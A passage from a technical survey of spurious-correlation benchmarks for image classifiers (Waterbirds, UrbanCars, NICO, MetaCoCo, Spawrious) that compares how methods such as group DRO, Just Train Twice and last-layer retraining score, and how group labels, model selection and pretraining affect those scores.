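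Roder and Schweighofer add the missing combinations of object and background to the training set. They label a few hundred images by hand, patch by patch, and train a small network on them to separate foreground from background. Another model fills in the holes where the objects were. They then paste each object onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class. On Waterbirds without its minority groups, this raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% under ERM to about 92%. They also tested the method on all six Spawrious splits and report that it outperformed earlier methods across their benchmarks. It suits the M2M splits because it adds combinations their training images lack, such as bulldogs and labradors against the same kind of background.

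## What the five datasets measure: one classifier scored on all of them

Waterbirds, UrbanCars, NICO, MetaCoCo and Spawrious all test how well a classifier performs when an object's surroundings change, but their scores don't mean the same thing.

| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | NICO, NICO++ | MetaCoCo | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Birds pasted onto photographs | Cars and second objects pasted onto photographs | Web photographs | Web photographs | Pictures generated from prompts |
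| Classes | 2 | 2 | 19 (NICO++: 80) | 100, of which 20 are for testing | 4 |
| Backgrounds or contexts | 2 types | 2 types of background, 2 types of second object | 188 (NICO++: 10 shared, plus 10 for each class) | 155 | 6 |
| Correlation in training | 95% | 95% for each cue | Depends on the split | Not set | O2O: 97% and 87%; M2M: 100% between pairs |
| What the test changes | Frequencies | Frequencies | Frequencies or contexts, depending on the split | Classes, and often contexts | Pairing (plus one new background in O2O-Medium) |
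| Main measure | Worst-group accuracy | Three gaps | Average accuracy | Average accuracy over episodes | Average accuracy |
| Usual information besides class labels | Group labels, at least for validation | Group labels, at least for validation | None, or context labels | None | Two training environments |

### One classifier, many scores

Suppose that a classifier follows the background in 30% of images, picked at random, and judges the object in the other 70% with 95% accuracy. This classifier is invented, and its scores are calculations, not experimental results. Write $r$ for the share of images in which it follows the background, $a$ for its accuracy when it judges the object, and $h$ for how often the background points to the right class. Its accuracy is

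$$\text{accuracy} = (1-r)\,a + r\,h$$

Judging the object contributes 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5 points, on every dataset. The background adds between 0 and 30 points, depending on $h$:

- On Waterbirds, $h$ is 1 for birds on their usual background and 0 for the others, which gives 96.5% and 66.5%. Weighted by the training shares, the average is 95.0%.
- On Spawrious, every test background normally belongs to another breed, so $h$ is 0.
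- On a NICO test with ten classes and unseen contexts, the background rule can only guess, so $h$ is 1/10.
- In a five-way MetaCoCo episode whose contexts reveal nothing about the class, $h$ is 1/5.

UrbanCars has two cues, the background and a second object. If the classifier follows the background in 20% of images and the second object in another 10%, it gets 96.5% right when both cues are usual, 76.5% when only the background is unusual, 86.5% when only the second object is unusual, and 66.5% when both are.

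The last column of the table shows a different classifier, which ignores the surroundings completely but judges objects with only 69.5% accuracy.

| Score | Follows the surroundings in 30% of images | Ignores the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reweighted average | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| UrbanCars, in-distribution accuracy | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| UrbanCars, background gap | −18.5 | 0 |
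| UrbanCars, object gap | −8.5 | 0 |
| UrbanCars, combined gap | −28.5 | 0 |
| Spawrious | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| NICO, ten classes, unseen contexts | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| MetaCoCo, five-way, uninformative contexts | 72.5% | 69.5% |

The first classifier relies on the background equally often on all five datasets, but its scores range from 66.5% to 95.0%. It scores 3 points higher on NICO and 6 points higher on MetaCoCo than on Spawrious, only because it can guess correctly by luck on those two. On O2O-Medium, where the corgis stand on a background that no breed had in training, it would score 68.4%.

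### What each test can separate

A single NICO score can't determine both $r$ and $a$. A classifier that follows the background in 20% of images and judges objects with 84% accuracy would also score 69.5%, so the two classifiers are indistinguishable on NICO.

Adding the score on familiar contexts doesn't necessarily help. If every class appears equally often in each training context, the background rule does no better than chance there either, so both classifiers score 69.5% before and after the change in context. NICO's adversarial setting, where a context can point to a particular wrong class, suits the question better.

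Waterbirds provides two measurements, which are enough to find both unknowns. Accuracy is 96.5% for birds on usual backgrounds and 66.5% for birds on unusual ones, and the difference of 30 points is $r$. Dividing 66.5% by the remaining 70% gives $a$, 95%. Worst-group accuracy alone would not be enough to find $r$ and $a$, since a classifier that ignored backgrounds and got a third of all birds wrong would have nearly the same score.

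Papers on Waterbirds usually report the reweighted average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy. In this simple model, those two figures are enough to calculate $r$, because the average exceeds the worst group by $0.95\,r$. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% and 60.0% for ERM, which gives an $r$ of 39%. Some of that is probably due to a bias toward the more common answer, "landbird".

UrbanCars can also separate the two cues. Accuracy falls by 20 points when only the background is unusual and by 10 when only the second object is, which recovers the shares exactly. The published gaps would be 1.5 points smaller because they are measured from in-distribution accuracy. The estimates are less precise than on Waterbirds. With 250 test images for each combination of cues, the 20 points have a standard error of about 3, compared with about 1 for the 30 points on Waterbirds, averaged over the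 two classes.

The invented classifier follows one cue at a time, and its losses add up, so it loses 30 points when both cues are unusual. Real networks behave differently. The ERM network that Li and colleagues trained got about 99.2% right when both cues were usual. It lost 17 points with an unusual background, 13 with an unusual object and 71 with both, which is more than twice the sum of the two separate losses. We would expect this from a network that adds up the evidence from all cues, as in Alavi's linear model. The 30% therefore describes a score. A network has no fixed share of images in which it uses the background, and the same network would look less reliant on the background in a test with easier objects.

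The confusion table Lynch and colleagues published for Spawrious can be used to distinguish the two classifiers. On O2O-Hard, the test bulldogs stand on mountains, the usual background of dachshunds. If its errors about the dog itself are evenly spread, the first classifier would label 31% of these bulldogs as dachshunds, about 1% as labradors and about 1% as corgis. A classifier with the same overall accuracy that ignored backgrounds would label about 11% as each wrong breed. Breeds that look alike complicate the comparison, so the same confusions measured on a neutral background would be a useful baseline.

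Zhang and colleagues report one average for each method on MetaCoCo, combining different kinds of episode. The invented classifier gets 96.5% when the context always reveals the class and 66.5% when it always suggests a wrong one. If one fifth of the episodes are of the first kind and four fifths are of the second, it averages 72.5%, the same accuracy it gets when context is uninformative.

### Control and realism

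These calculations assume that the object is equally easy to judge on every background. If it isn't, the difference between usual and unusual backgrounds becomes

$$r + (1-r)\,(a_{\text{usual}} - a_{\text{unusual}})$$

If object accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on unusual backgrounds, the estimate would rise from 30 to 37 points. The same drop would give an estimate of 10 points for a classifier that never used the background.

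Pasting is the best protection against this error. If researchers assign birds to backgrounds at random, the birds on land and on water are equally hard to recognise on average, though some may still blend into the forest. In photographs, the surroundings also change how the object appears. A swimming dog may show only its head, and people photograph a dog on a beach from further away than one on a sofa. Waterbirds excludes these differences, because a pasted mallard keeps the same outline on a lake and among bamboo. That makes the background effect easier to measure but less like the changes a classifier would face outside the test.

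Even when the background is fully controlled, images within a group still vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds without changing the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy dropped noticeably for most of the methods tested. One of them, PDE, scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 35% on the altered one. A classifier's accuracy on any mix of the four groups is at least its worst-group accuracy only if the birds within each group stay similar.

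NICO uses real photographs, so researchers can't control the object's pose, size or lighting. They could make up for some of this by training one network on images where context correlates with class and another on images where contexts are balanced, then testing both on the same photographs. Harder photographs would lower both networks' accuracy, so the first network's additional drop would be a better estimate of the shortcut's effect. But some combinations of object and context are scarce, which limits how strong a correlation researchers can build and how precisely they can test it.

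Scores on different splits of NICO++ can differ widely. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* reports 87.4% worst-group accuracy for foxes and wolves in two contexts. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give 37.8% as the best result for 60 classes in six contexts. The second split has 360 class-context combinations instead of four, so the lowest score among them is much lower even for an equally good classifier. If a classifier's true accuracy were 85% in every combination, and each had 50 test images, the lowest measured score would typically be about 68%.

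Generated pictures can show any breed in any scene and look much like photographs, but the generator may draw a breed less well in some scenes than in others. Assigning prompts at random can't even out these differences the way random backgrounds even out differences between pasted birds, because the generator draws a new dog along with each scene.

### Do methods rank the same on different datasets?

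Alavi tested the same methods on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and two Spawrious splits. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the methods. ShortcutProbe needs no group labels. The PEEL scores are for the version with image-editing models.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious O2O-Hard | Spawrious M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
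| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For these scores, it is 0.77 between the two pasted datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and 0.81 between the two Spawrious splits. It is only 0.14–0.35 between either pasted dataset and either Spawrious split. With only six methods, any of these correlations could be due to chance.

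Individual results are more convincing. ShortcutProbe gains 68 points over ERM on UrbanCars and nothing on Spawrious. Just Train Twice, which looks for training images that contradict the shortcut, gains 51 points on UrbanCars but loses 7.5 on M2M-Hard, which has no such images. Group DRO and last-layer retraining beat ERM in all four columns, but which of the two is better varies by dataset, as does whether the methods without group labels help at all.

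The rankings of methods differ more between Waterbirds and NICO++. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including these two. Bell and colleagues compared the published worst-group accuracies and found that scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

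The tests differ enough to make this plausible. Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, but they classify NICO++ instead by its uneven numbers of images and by combinations that are missing from training. Groups in NICO++ range from 0 to 811 training images.

Noise probably also plays a part. In their own runs on NICO++, Bell and colleagues got 33.33% for group DRO, 35.56% for resampling the training images, and 37.78% for the best method, focal loss, which gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly. These scores equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45, which suggests that the worst group has 45 test images. If so, the best method beat group DRO by two images, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The published NICO++ scores have a standard deviation of only 5.8 points across methods, so much of their order could be due to chance. Still,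 Feng and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement for group DRO and IRM when measuring accuracy over whole contexts, which contain far more images, so the difference between the datasets is probably real, even if the exact ranking isn't reliable.

Bell and colleagues suggest a way to predict which datasets will agree. They train one network with ERM and another that weights each image by the inverse of its group's size, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst group's test images $X$:

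$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ERM})}$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot, which the paper takes as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task hard. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds raised $K$, and adding noise to the background lowered it. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes also had a $K$ of 1.32. The paper recommends choosing a method that did well on the dataset with the most similar $K$. Of three selection strategies, this one gave the best result on five of eight datasets.

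Backgrounds can still be harmful when $K$ is low, because $K$ measures only how much reweighting helps. In an M2M split of Spawrious, all training groups are the same size, so the reweighted network is just another ERM network and $K$ should be close to zero. Yet the background rule there fails on every test image. On NICO++, reweighting can't help a group that has no training images.

Results agree more readily when the test changes less. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares methods on Waterbirds at the usual 95% correlation and at 100%. CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the images with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure work without group labels.

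| Method | Worst group, 95% correlation | Worst group, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |

All three lose 15–19 points, and their order stays the same. The second version has no exceptions to the shortcut, so Learning from Failure's 15-point lead over ERM on that version must come from something other than finding them.

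*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tests a method on another pair of datasets, UrbanCars and NICO. The method adjusts CLIP's answers without training on either dataset's correlation, and it outperforms unadjusted CLIP on both. The best variant on UrbanCars depends on the size of the CLIP network, so the results support the general approach more than any particular ranking of the variants.

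None of these comparisons includes MetaCoCo. Methods tested on MetaCoCo learn each new class from one or five images, while those in the other comparisons either train on many images of fixed classes or use CLIP to match images to class names. A shared ranking would need methods that work in both settings, such as a frozen pretrained network with a simple classifier on top.

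## How much of a score comes from group labels, model selection and pretraining?

Sagawa and colleagues tuned plain ERM for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and got 63.7%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) also tuned plain ERM this way and reported 85.5%. Both teams started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the same 4,795 images. Choices such as the learning rate and the stopping point can therefore shift a score by more than 20 points, about as much as most new methods gain. To tell whether a method is responsible for its score, we need to know which background labels its developers used, how they chose the final network and how that network was pretrained.

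### Balancing classes or groups

Idrissi and colleagues compared two of the simplest remedies, which keep the ordinary loss and change only the mix of training images. Subsampling discards images until every class, or every group, is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws those from smaller classes or groups more often. The table shows the mix each method produces on Waterbirds.

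| Training mix | Different images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Classes reweighted | 4,795 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Classes subsampled | 2,226 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Groups reweighted | 4,795 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Groups subsampled | 224 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

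Balancing the classes removes the surplus of landbirds, but the background still matches the bird 95% of the time. Only balancing the groups breaks that correlation, and it requires a background label for every training image.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, trained each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, group subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with less than 5% of the training images. Group reweighting reached 87.6% and their version of group DRO 87.1%, and the differences among the three are within the noise. Class reweighting reached 86.1%, while class subsampling, at 82.4%, did worse than ERM. They suspect that class subsampling can discard too many of the rare images. On Waterbirds this could apply only to landbirds on water, which drop from 184 to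 about 56, because class subsampling keeps every waterbird.

Reweighting and subsampling give the same mix of groups but behave differently in long training runs. With reweighting, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times in one pass, while on average only a third of the landbirds on land appear at all. The network can soon memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The best reweighted run stopped after three passes, and the best subsampled run stopped after about 175. When Idrissi and colleagues counted only runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping, group reweighting lost an average of 12 points over four datasets and group subsampling lost 1.5.

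Theory for linear classifiers supports the same conclusion. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty on the weights, logistic regression ends up at the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the images closest to it, so giving an image more weight doesn't move it, although removing images can.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* avoids background labels in training by letting a first network pick the images that need more weight:

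1. Train a network with ERM for $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect the training images it gets wrong in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network on data in which every image in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other image once.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40–60 passes over the training data. A network that trains for much longer fits nearly all its training images, so the error set contains few images.

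The method treats early mistakes as exceptions to the shortcut. The error set did contain 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. The published rates for each group imply that another 27% were landbirds on water and about 53% were waterbirds on water, their usual background. The waterbirds on water were probably included because waterbirds are the smaller class. When the researchers removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so correcting the class imbalance is an important part of what the method does. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, class reweighting, which has no first network, came within a point of the full method's score.

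Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the choice of images within a group hardly matters.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-50 is a linear classifier that turns 2,048 features into a label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace this layer and leave the rest of the network alone:

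1. Train the whole network with ERM, without background labels.
2. Remove the last layer and compute the features $z(x)$ of each validation image.
3. Draw a balanced subset $B$ of the validation set. On Waterbirds it has 133 images from each group, or 532 in total.
4. Fit a new last layer $W$ to this subset:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(W z(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1$$

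5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting layers.

The penalty $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many weights to exactly zero. This matters because there are four times as many features as images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

Just Train Twice uses the validation labels only to choose settings, whereas last-layer retraining also uses them for training. Kirichenko and colleagues sensibly argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the classifier, but this difference makes a direct comparison between the two methods uneven.

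### Scores and the labels behind them

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, also train on the validation labels. They train a network to recognise the background, use it to estimate how likely each training image is to show land or water, and run group DRO with these probabilities. An image of a marshy shore can then count partly towards two groups. The table compares this method, PG-DRO, with the others, using historical results from papers that first appeared between 2019 and 2023.

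| Method | Results from | Background labels on training images | Background labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | None | None | 74.9% |
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | None | To choose settings | 85.5% |
| Class subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | None | To choose settings | 82.4% |
| Class reweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | None | To choose settings | 86.1% |
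| Just Train Twice | *Just Train Twice* | None | To choose settings | 86.7% |
| PG-DRO | Ghosal and Li | None | To train and to choose settings | 91.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | None | To train and to choose settings | 92.9% |
| Group reweighting | Idrissi and colleagues | All | To choose settings | 87.6% |
| Group subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | All | To choose settings | 89.1% |
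| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | All | To choose settings | 91.4% |

More labels don't guarantee a higher score. Last-layer retraining needs background labels for 1,199 images, and group DRO needs them for 5,994. Other methods fall in between and use training sets where only some images have these labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) assign the remaining images to groups in whatever way makes the worst-group loss highest, while keeping the groups at roughly their known proportions. They deliberately avoid guessing each image's true group, because in data about people the group may be something a person chose not to reveal.

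Two newer methods refine these ideas. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, hold back a tenth of the training images, train on the rest with ERM, and then fit the last layer to the held-back images. These have no background labels. Half of the labelled validation set guides how much weight each held-back image gets. For image $i$ and group $g$, the method computes

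$$I_{i,g} = -\,\nabla L_g^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the image's loss, $\nabla L_g$ the gradient of the group's average loss and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, all with respect to the last layer. A negative value means that more weight on the image would lower the group's loss. The method adjusts the weights, refits the layer and repeats. Leaving out $H$ reduced the score from 92.9% to 87.5%.

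*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* extends group DRO to cases where a group's test images differ from its training images. Before each training step, the method moves an image's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. Smaller groups therefore get a wider safety margin. The limit is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

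| Result from 2025 or 2026 | Setting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group-robust reweighting | Background labels on validation images only | 92.9% |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | Background labels on all images | 90.8% |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | The same, with three mislabelled species corrected | 95.1% |
| Last-layer retraining, repeated by Alavi | Balanced data for the last layer | 92.2% |
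| Background swapping by Roder and Schweighofer | No minority groups in training; a few hundred images labelled patch by patch | about 92% |

Apart from the result with corrected labels, these scores are no better than those from 2022. Even the original group DRO result is within sampling error of all of them.

### Choosing a network without group labels

Several methods that train without background labels still depend heavily on them to tune their settings. Selecting settings for Just Train Twice by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its Waterbirds score from 86.7% to 62.5%. The same change lowered the score of Learning from Failure from 78.0% to 44.1% and that of CVaR DRO from 75.9% to 62.0%. Tuning for average accuracy tended to favour weaker regularisation and longer training, which let a network memorise the exceptions.

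Idrissi and colleagues ran the same comparison on two image datasets and two text datasets. The averages below are calculated from their published scores and losses.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

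Class reweighting with group labels only in validation (76.2%) beats group subsampling with group labels only in training (68.4%). This supports the paper's conclusion that the labels matter most for model selection. Having labels only in training is a little artificial, though, since a team could set aside some of its labelled training images for validation. Without any group labels, Just Train Twice does worse than ERM.

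A small number of group labels can be enough. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but 76.0% with a twentieth. A twentieth contains about seven waterbirds on land, so one more correct answer raises that group's measured accuracy by about 14 points. PG-DRO still reached 89.2% with a twentieth. It probably does better because its first network learns what land and water look like from every labelled image, including those from common groups.

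Results without group labels also depend on the mix of images in the validation set. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each class is on land and half on water, so accuracy on the set reflects background reliance even without background labels. Two invented classifiers show this. Classifier A gets 99% of birds right on their usual background, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Classifier B gets 93% right on usual backgrounds and 91% on unusual ones.

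| How the classifiers are compared | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Average, validation set as published | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| Worse of the two classes, validation set as published | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| Average, validation set as skewed as the training set | 97.8% | 92.9% |
| Worse of the two classes, validation set as skewed as the training set | 97.0% | 92.9% |

With the published validation set, B scores higher than A on all these measures. If the validation set had the same mix of groups as the training set, B would score higher only on worst-group accuracy. The average that Sagawa and colleagues introduced instead weights the groups by their training shares, so A scores higher on it even with the published set. If the other teams tuned for that average, this would explain why their scores fell so far.

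Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and report that choosing the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class is surprisingly effective without any group information. This is easy to explain on Waterbirds, because accuracy on waterbirds in the balanced validation set is the average of the accuracies for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A developer who set aside part of a skewed training set would not have this balance. In 1,199 images with the training mix, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land. Labelling the backgrounds might still be enough to choose a model, since Just Train Twice managed with about 13 such images.

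At least one method, SELF, scores high on Waterbirds without group labels in training or validation, according to Qiao and colleagues. SELF retrains the network's last layer on a roughly balanced set of images, built from those on which two versions of the network disagree. They report its worst-group accuracy as 93.0%, slightly above their own method, so a high score on this dataset does not require background labels. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, SELF scored 83.9%, several points below the best methods that use validation labels.

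### What ERM has already learned

Last-layer retraining can work only if the features contain usable information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this information more directly by training a ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds and then evaluating it on test birds placed on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
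|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background is removed, all four networks recognise the birds about equally well. Even the one trained without any exceptions to the shortcut scores 94%. The network's output for a whole picture is also close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. ERM therefore teaches a network features of both the bird and the background, but the last layer puts too much weight on the background, much as in Alavi's linear model of UrbanCars.

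The network in the bottom row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images is about the same as ERM's. Natural scenery may cause errors because the network wasn't trained to ignore it, or the network may have learned a link between birds and water in pretraining. A worst-group accuracy of about 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that a network learned the shortcut from the Waterbirds training set.

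Results were similar on the reverse task, where the label was the background and the bird was the misleading cue. ERM scored 77.4% in the worst group at the usual 95% correlation. Networks here seem to use whatever predicts the label, with no special preference for backgrounds.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether specialised training produces better features than ERM. They trained networks with different methods, then replaced each network's last layer with one fitted to balanced data.

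| Training | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over ERM disappears after retraining. Reweighting by class or group gave similar results, and none of these methods then beat ERM by more than 1–2 points on any dataset tested. Most of the methods' gains on Waterbirds therefore seem to come from better weighting of features that ERM learns anyway.

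Retraining also removes most of the effect of the training settings. In eight ERM runs with different settings, Kirichenko and colleagues got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%. After retraining, the range was 88.0–93.1%, and the run that had scored 24.1% reached 88.0%. Much of the variation in published ERM scores therefore probably comes from differences in the last layer.

All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the object features attributed to ERM may come partly from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits in five classes, each with a usual colour. At a correlation strength of 95%, its worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 91.6%. When every digit had its usual colour, worst-group accuracy was 0% before retraining and 77.3% after. ERM can therefore learn object features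 without pretraining, at least when the objects are simple and there are many images of them, neither of which is true of Waterbirds.

### What pretraining contributes

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their Waterbirds experiments with a ResNet-50 trained from random initialization and with one pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on the Waterbirds training set.

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on Waterbirds with ERM | Last layer | Worst-group accuracy |
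|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | From ERM | 6.9% |
| No | Yes | Retrained on balanced images | 53.9% |
| Yes | Yes | From ERM | 74.9% |
| Yes | No | Fitted to balanced images | 88.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Retrained on balanced images | 92.9% |

Without pretraining, even the balanced last layer does little better than chance. With ImageNet features, a linear classifier fitted to a few hundred balanced validation images scores 88.7%, more than most of the methods in the historical table. Training on the 4,795 Waterbirds images adds only 4.2 points, about two and a half standard errors. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone gives a similar score, 89.3%.

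Training set size is the likely reason. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, last-layer retraining reached 85.0% without pretraining and 88.3% with it. On NICO++, whose training splits are also much larger than the Waterbirds training set, starting from random parameters lowered ERM's score by about 23 points.

ImageNet pretraining probably also helps on Waterbirds because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, including albatrosses, pelicans, juncos and goldfinches, which are all in CUB too. The CUB website warns that some of its photographs appear in ImageNet, so a pretrained network may already have seen some of the test birds. This would make the birds easier to recognise in all four groups. It doesn't explain differences between methods that start from the same network, because the original photographs don't show which background a bird would later be pasted onto. But it makes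 Waterbirds a poor guide to tasks where no such pretraining is available, such as classifying an unusual kind of medical scan.

Stronger pretrained networks raise the scores further. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNext, a newer architecture, with plain ERM, retrained its last layer and reached 97%. They also found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rises almost linearly with a network's accuracy on ordinary test data. Better general recognition thus raised the score more than any of the specialised training methods did.

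However, a perfect bird expert would score only about 93%, because the dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. To reach 97%, the network must classify at least half of these meadowlarks, towhees and pewees as waterbirds, matching their training labels.

A stronger pretrained network also helped on Spawrious, where Rammohan and colleagues used DINOv2, and on NICO++, where Lyou and colleagues used CLIP. But even the largest DINOv2 network classified only about half of its worst group correctly on M2M-Hard, so a large pretrained network can still rely on the background if its last layer is trained on skewed data.

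### Can Waterbirds still separate good methods?

The standard Waterbirds test hardly distinguishes good methods from one another. It easily separates a careless ERM run from a method that deals with the background, but most good methods with a ResNet-50 score between 89% and 93%, and sampling error alone can produce differences of about 3 points. Label errors account for much of the remaining error. In the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets, correcting the labels of three species raised group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1% and the paper's own method from 90.8% to 95.1%. Both gains are more than three times the gap between the two methods.

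The case for keeping Waterbirds is that researchers can change one thing about it at a time, which they can't do with found photographs. In the same paper, the researchers altered the group of waterbirds on land so that the training images showed only waterfowl and the test images only seabirds. Each method had background labels for the training images.

| Method | Standard Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in the test |
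|---|---|---|
| LISA, which blends pairs of training images | 89.2% | 79.1% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced training images | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| PDE, which starts with balanced groups and adds data in stages | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | 90.8% | 93.7% |

The five methods' scores differ by at most 1.6 points on the standard test and by up to almost 15 on the altered one. Two methods score higher on the altered test, which is supposedly harder, because the altered group no longer includes the mislabelled landbirds. PDE's much larger drop in the same paper, about 35 points, was on CelebA.

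Roder and Schweighofer removed both minority groups from the training set, which widened the gap between methods even further. Group DRO then has no minority-group images to give more weight to, while background swapping can still create them.

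## Do the scores predict behaviour on ordinary photographs and in vision-language models?

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for each Waterbirds group from OpenAI's original CLIP, which was not trained on the dataset. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. These gaps can't come from the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of birds appear on matching backgrounds. Either CLIP had learned to link birds with scenery from its captioned web images, or some birds were harder for it to recognise on unusual backgrounds. Pasted pictures can therefore reveal a weakness that a model already had, but they can't show how much it matters in unedited photographs.

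### CounterAnimal: common and uncommon surroundings

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal from unaltered photographs:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300–800 photographs of each.
2. They removed wrong labels, damaged files, and pictures in which the animal was largely hidden or took up too little of the frame.
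3. They labelled each background by hand as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, grass, sky or tree.
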